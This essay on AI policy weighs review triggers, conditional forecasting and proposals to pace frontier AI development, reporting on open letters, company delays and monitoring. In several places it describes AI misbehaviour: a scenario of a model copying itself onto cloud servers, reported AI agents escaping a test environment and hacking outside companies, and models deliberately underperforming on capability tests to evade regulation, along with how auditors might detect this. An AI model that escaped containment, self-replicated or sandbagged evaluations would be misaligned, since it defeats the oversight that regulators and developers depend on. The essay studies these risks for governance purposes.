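A review is of little use if the government can't carry out the resulting decision. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from the capabilities a government would need. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to make the cloud provider switch the servers off.

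The method begins with four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each, the team chooses three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looks for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. This is meant to prevent a lopsided list like the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning, 12 of which involved terrorism.

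For each scenario, raters then assess each action a government might take, such as shutting down a data centre. They ask whether the action would apply, whether the government could take it in time and whether anything could replace it. In the small pilot, raters usually judged that governments couldn't act in time without specific preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 actions rated, so being unable to take even one could make the whole response fail.

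This kind of planning reduces the need for thresholds but doesn't remove it. Mengesha and colleagues would repeat the exercise whenever conditions cross "pre-agreed signposts", which are review triggers.

### Forecasts with and without a policy

Preparing a policy doesn't show whether it is worth adopting. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, describes policy work as predicting what the future is likely to be and how an intervention would change it. In 2026 it ran a competition for policy briefs based on five forecasts and received 29 entries. The briefs were four pages long because an official may have 15 minutes to read one and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

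An early example of the second kind of prediction comes from a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Participants estimated the chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around them. They put it at 90% without a rule to stop language models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces, and at 67% with one. They gave such a rule a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. If the rule accounts for the whole 23-point difference, a campaign that raised its chance of adoption from 7% to 17% would reduce the risk by 0.10 × 23 = 2.3 points. A minister can compare that reduction with the cost of the campaign, which isn't possible with the 90% forecast alone.

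These numbers came from five or six people per question, and some of the workshop's forecasts look poor in hindsight. Participants gave a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be mandatory by 2026, but President Biden's executive order, since revoked, introduced that requirement later in 2023.

In another conditional forecast, the workshop's participants gave US limits on training compute a 10% chance by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. If governments act mainly after disasters, it is worth having a carefully drafted rule ready, even if no threshold ever triggers it.

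### Matching the evidence to the policy

Sarma and colleagues match different areas of AI policy to different kinds of evidence instead of using a single trigger. In their approach, security rules should follow demonstrated capability, labour policy should follow observed effects, and support for research should not depend on either.

For security, this means testing models before release, so governments need access to unreleased models and staff who can assess them. Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing laboratory too early does far less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability. They add that the danger depends on defenses as well as a model's capabilities. For example, a model capable of attacking a power plant is less dangerous if the plant's operators can defend it well.

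Research support should continue at a steady rate because research programmes and training take years to pay off, and computing facilities take years to build. A government that cut its research budget after every sceptical forecast and restored it after every new model would waste much of the money. It has less reason to keep the division of that budget fixed. If models suddenly get better at hacking, for example, it is sensible to move money into defensive research.

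### When jobs disappear without layoffs

AI's effects on employment may not take the expected form, even though labour policy is where waiting for observed effects sounds safest. Suppose a country has 200,000 fewer office jobs than if its earlier trend had continued, while employment in the rest of the economy keeps growing. Companies have laid off almost no one but have stopped hiring, and AI is one possible cause.

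A labour ministry watching for layoffs would miss this. Unemployment insurance, the usual support, would also miss many of the people affected, because it generally requires a work history, and a graduate who never got a first office job doesn't have one. Sarma and colleagues are right that such systems have to exist before the effects appear, but the systems also have to suit the form the effects take.

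The cause would be hard to establish. If the decline began before many offices used AI, AI is very unlikely to have started it. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring in earlier years might also be responsible. The size of the gap also depends on how analysts extend the earlier trend.

Some responses don't require an answer to this question. A person without work needs an income whatever the cause, and a government could extend support to new graduates straight away. Retraining does depend on the cause, because it makes little sense to train people for other office jobs if AI is about to take those too. A review trigger suits this situation better than an automatic one. For example, if the hiring of graduates into office jobs stayed 15% below its 2019 level for two quarters, the labour ministry might have 90 days to publish an analysis of the causes and a recommendation. (Both numbers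 are illustrative.)

### An open letter without a threshold

The debate about slowing AI development involves both security and research policy. Axios reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the first signatories, and the total later reached 1,386.

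The open letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises this distinction because it allowed people with very different views of the risk to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

Securing that agreement meant leaving any indicator, threshold or date out of the letter. In its endorsement, OpenAI wrote only that acceleration "may be so high" at some future point that the world will need to pace AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the letter's phrase "may need" as evasive.

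It is also easy to read too much into the number of signatures. In an early count, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams had signed, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone. That is evidence of serious concern among many senior people, but not of what a typical employee thinks. Some outsiders don't share the concern at all. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor, on a "hype train" around self-improving AI, and reports the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are partly business strategy.

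### Setting the thresholds first

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the letter in August. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It proposes that governments first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds based on "rigorous analysis". If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research into useful products, safety work or society's defences.

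IFP thinks that concrete thresholds could help opposing camps compromise. Suppose a sceptic sees a 5% chance that AI research will ever speed up enough to cross the threshold, and a worried researcher sees a 70% chance. Both can support a rule that takes effect only if the threshold is crossed, because the sceptic expects that it will probably never apply and the researcher expects it to apply when it matters. They will still argue about where to set the threshold, and IFP doesn't suggest a value, but that disagreement is narrower than one about whether to slow AI down.

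IFP also warns that if serious harm comes before anyone has prepared, politicians may adopt crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would also block beneficial uses of AI. In the meantime, it recommends steps worth taking even if automated research turns out to be harmless, such as giving CAISI at least $84 million a year.

### Four ways to limit the speed

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the response in more detail and offers four options, which the team calls tentative.

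| Option | Example | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Generate training data beforehand and use it after the pause |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Age limit on AI researchers | Only models that finished training nine months ago may help with AI research | Disguise AI research as other work |
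| Risk limit | At most a 1% existential risk per month | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

The age limit doesn't require anyone to recognise the critical moment. If AI speeds up research only a little, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule barely holds companies back. If progress becomes very fast, the rule holds them back much more. A sceptic and a worried researcher could therefore both accept the rule without first agreeing on a threshold.

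The risk limit comes closest to what people care about, but allowing each company a 1% risk every month can add up to a large total risk. If three companies each run that risk for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%. If the slowdown stretches the period to 36 months, the total rises to 66%. A cap on the total risk would avoid this problem. The team itself calls the 1% "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China.

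A risk limit also gives the assessors a lot of power. AI Futures Project notes that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes, whereas minimum shares of computing power would apply to every company equally.

### Anthropic's delay

In November Anthropic slowed down without any of these rules. Amodei announced that the company had moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff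 from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training only after an incident. The November decision shows that a company can also act on its own judgment before one, which counts against the claim that only automatic triggers can overcome competitive pressure.

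But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a decision that rests on its own judgment. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard than it met at the time, and *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. That makes January a review date, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the company is right to resume.

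Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all companies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk when he argued for pacing.

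This conditional forecast is useful, but it depends heavily on one model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

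### When companies measure themselves

All these rules create an incentive to influence the measurements. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A company wants high scores on ordinary benchmarks for its advertising, but it wants a low score on a test that would trigger a burdensome duty.

AI Futures Project thinks companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. It suggests that auditors briefly train a model on such tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and search the company's records for signs that it taught the model to fail. Regulators could also check whether scores cluster just below the threshold. If the threshold is 80% and seven models score between 77% and 79% while none scores between 80% and 82%, something other than ability is probably affecting the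 scores.

The incentive to cheat grows with the size of the response. A company has little reason to cheat if a high score leads only to a second test, but much more if it leads to a six-month halt. Review triggers therefore have another advantage, although they can also be too weak to matter. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between independent monitoring of Anthropic and bank supervision. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and a monitor that a company invites in has no such power.

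Amodei has since proposed legislation that would place evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These evaluators could check training records as well as final scores, but they would still need to report to someone who can impose a penalty.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also change the outcome by changing people's behaviour. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of past progress, but the US semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology plans. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

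A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that this can be useful, since a shared timetable helps companies and governments coordinate. AI forecasts can have the same effect, because investors who believe that AI will automate research by 2028 will pay for the data centres that make it more likely. A published threshold can also become a target, because the first company to cross it can show investors proof of its lead.

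Warnings can prevent what they predict, which makes them look wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI-led attack will shut down a power grid by the end of 2028. The government responds by improving the grid's defences, and no such attack succeeds. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, while a rival who said 10% gets 0.01 (lower is better).

The forecaster could avoid this by giving two probabilities, such as 70% if the defences stay as they are and 15% if the government improves them. If the government did improve them, only the 15% would count, for a score of about 0.02. A government that adopts a trigger faces the same problem, because if the trigger works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't appear in the statistics. Before the trigger takes effect, the government should write down what it expects would happen without it, so that a few years without that harm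 don't become an argument for repeal.
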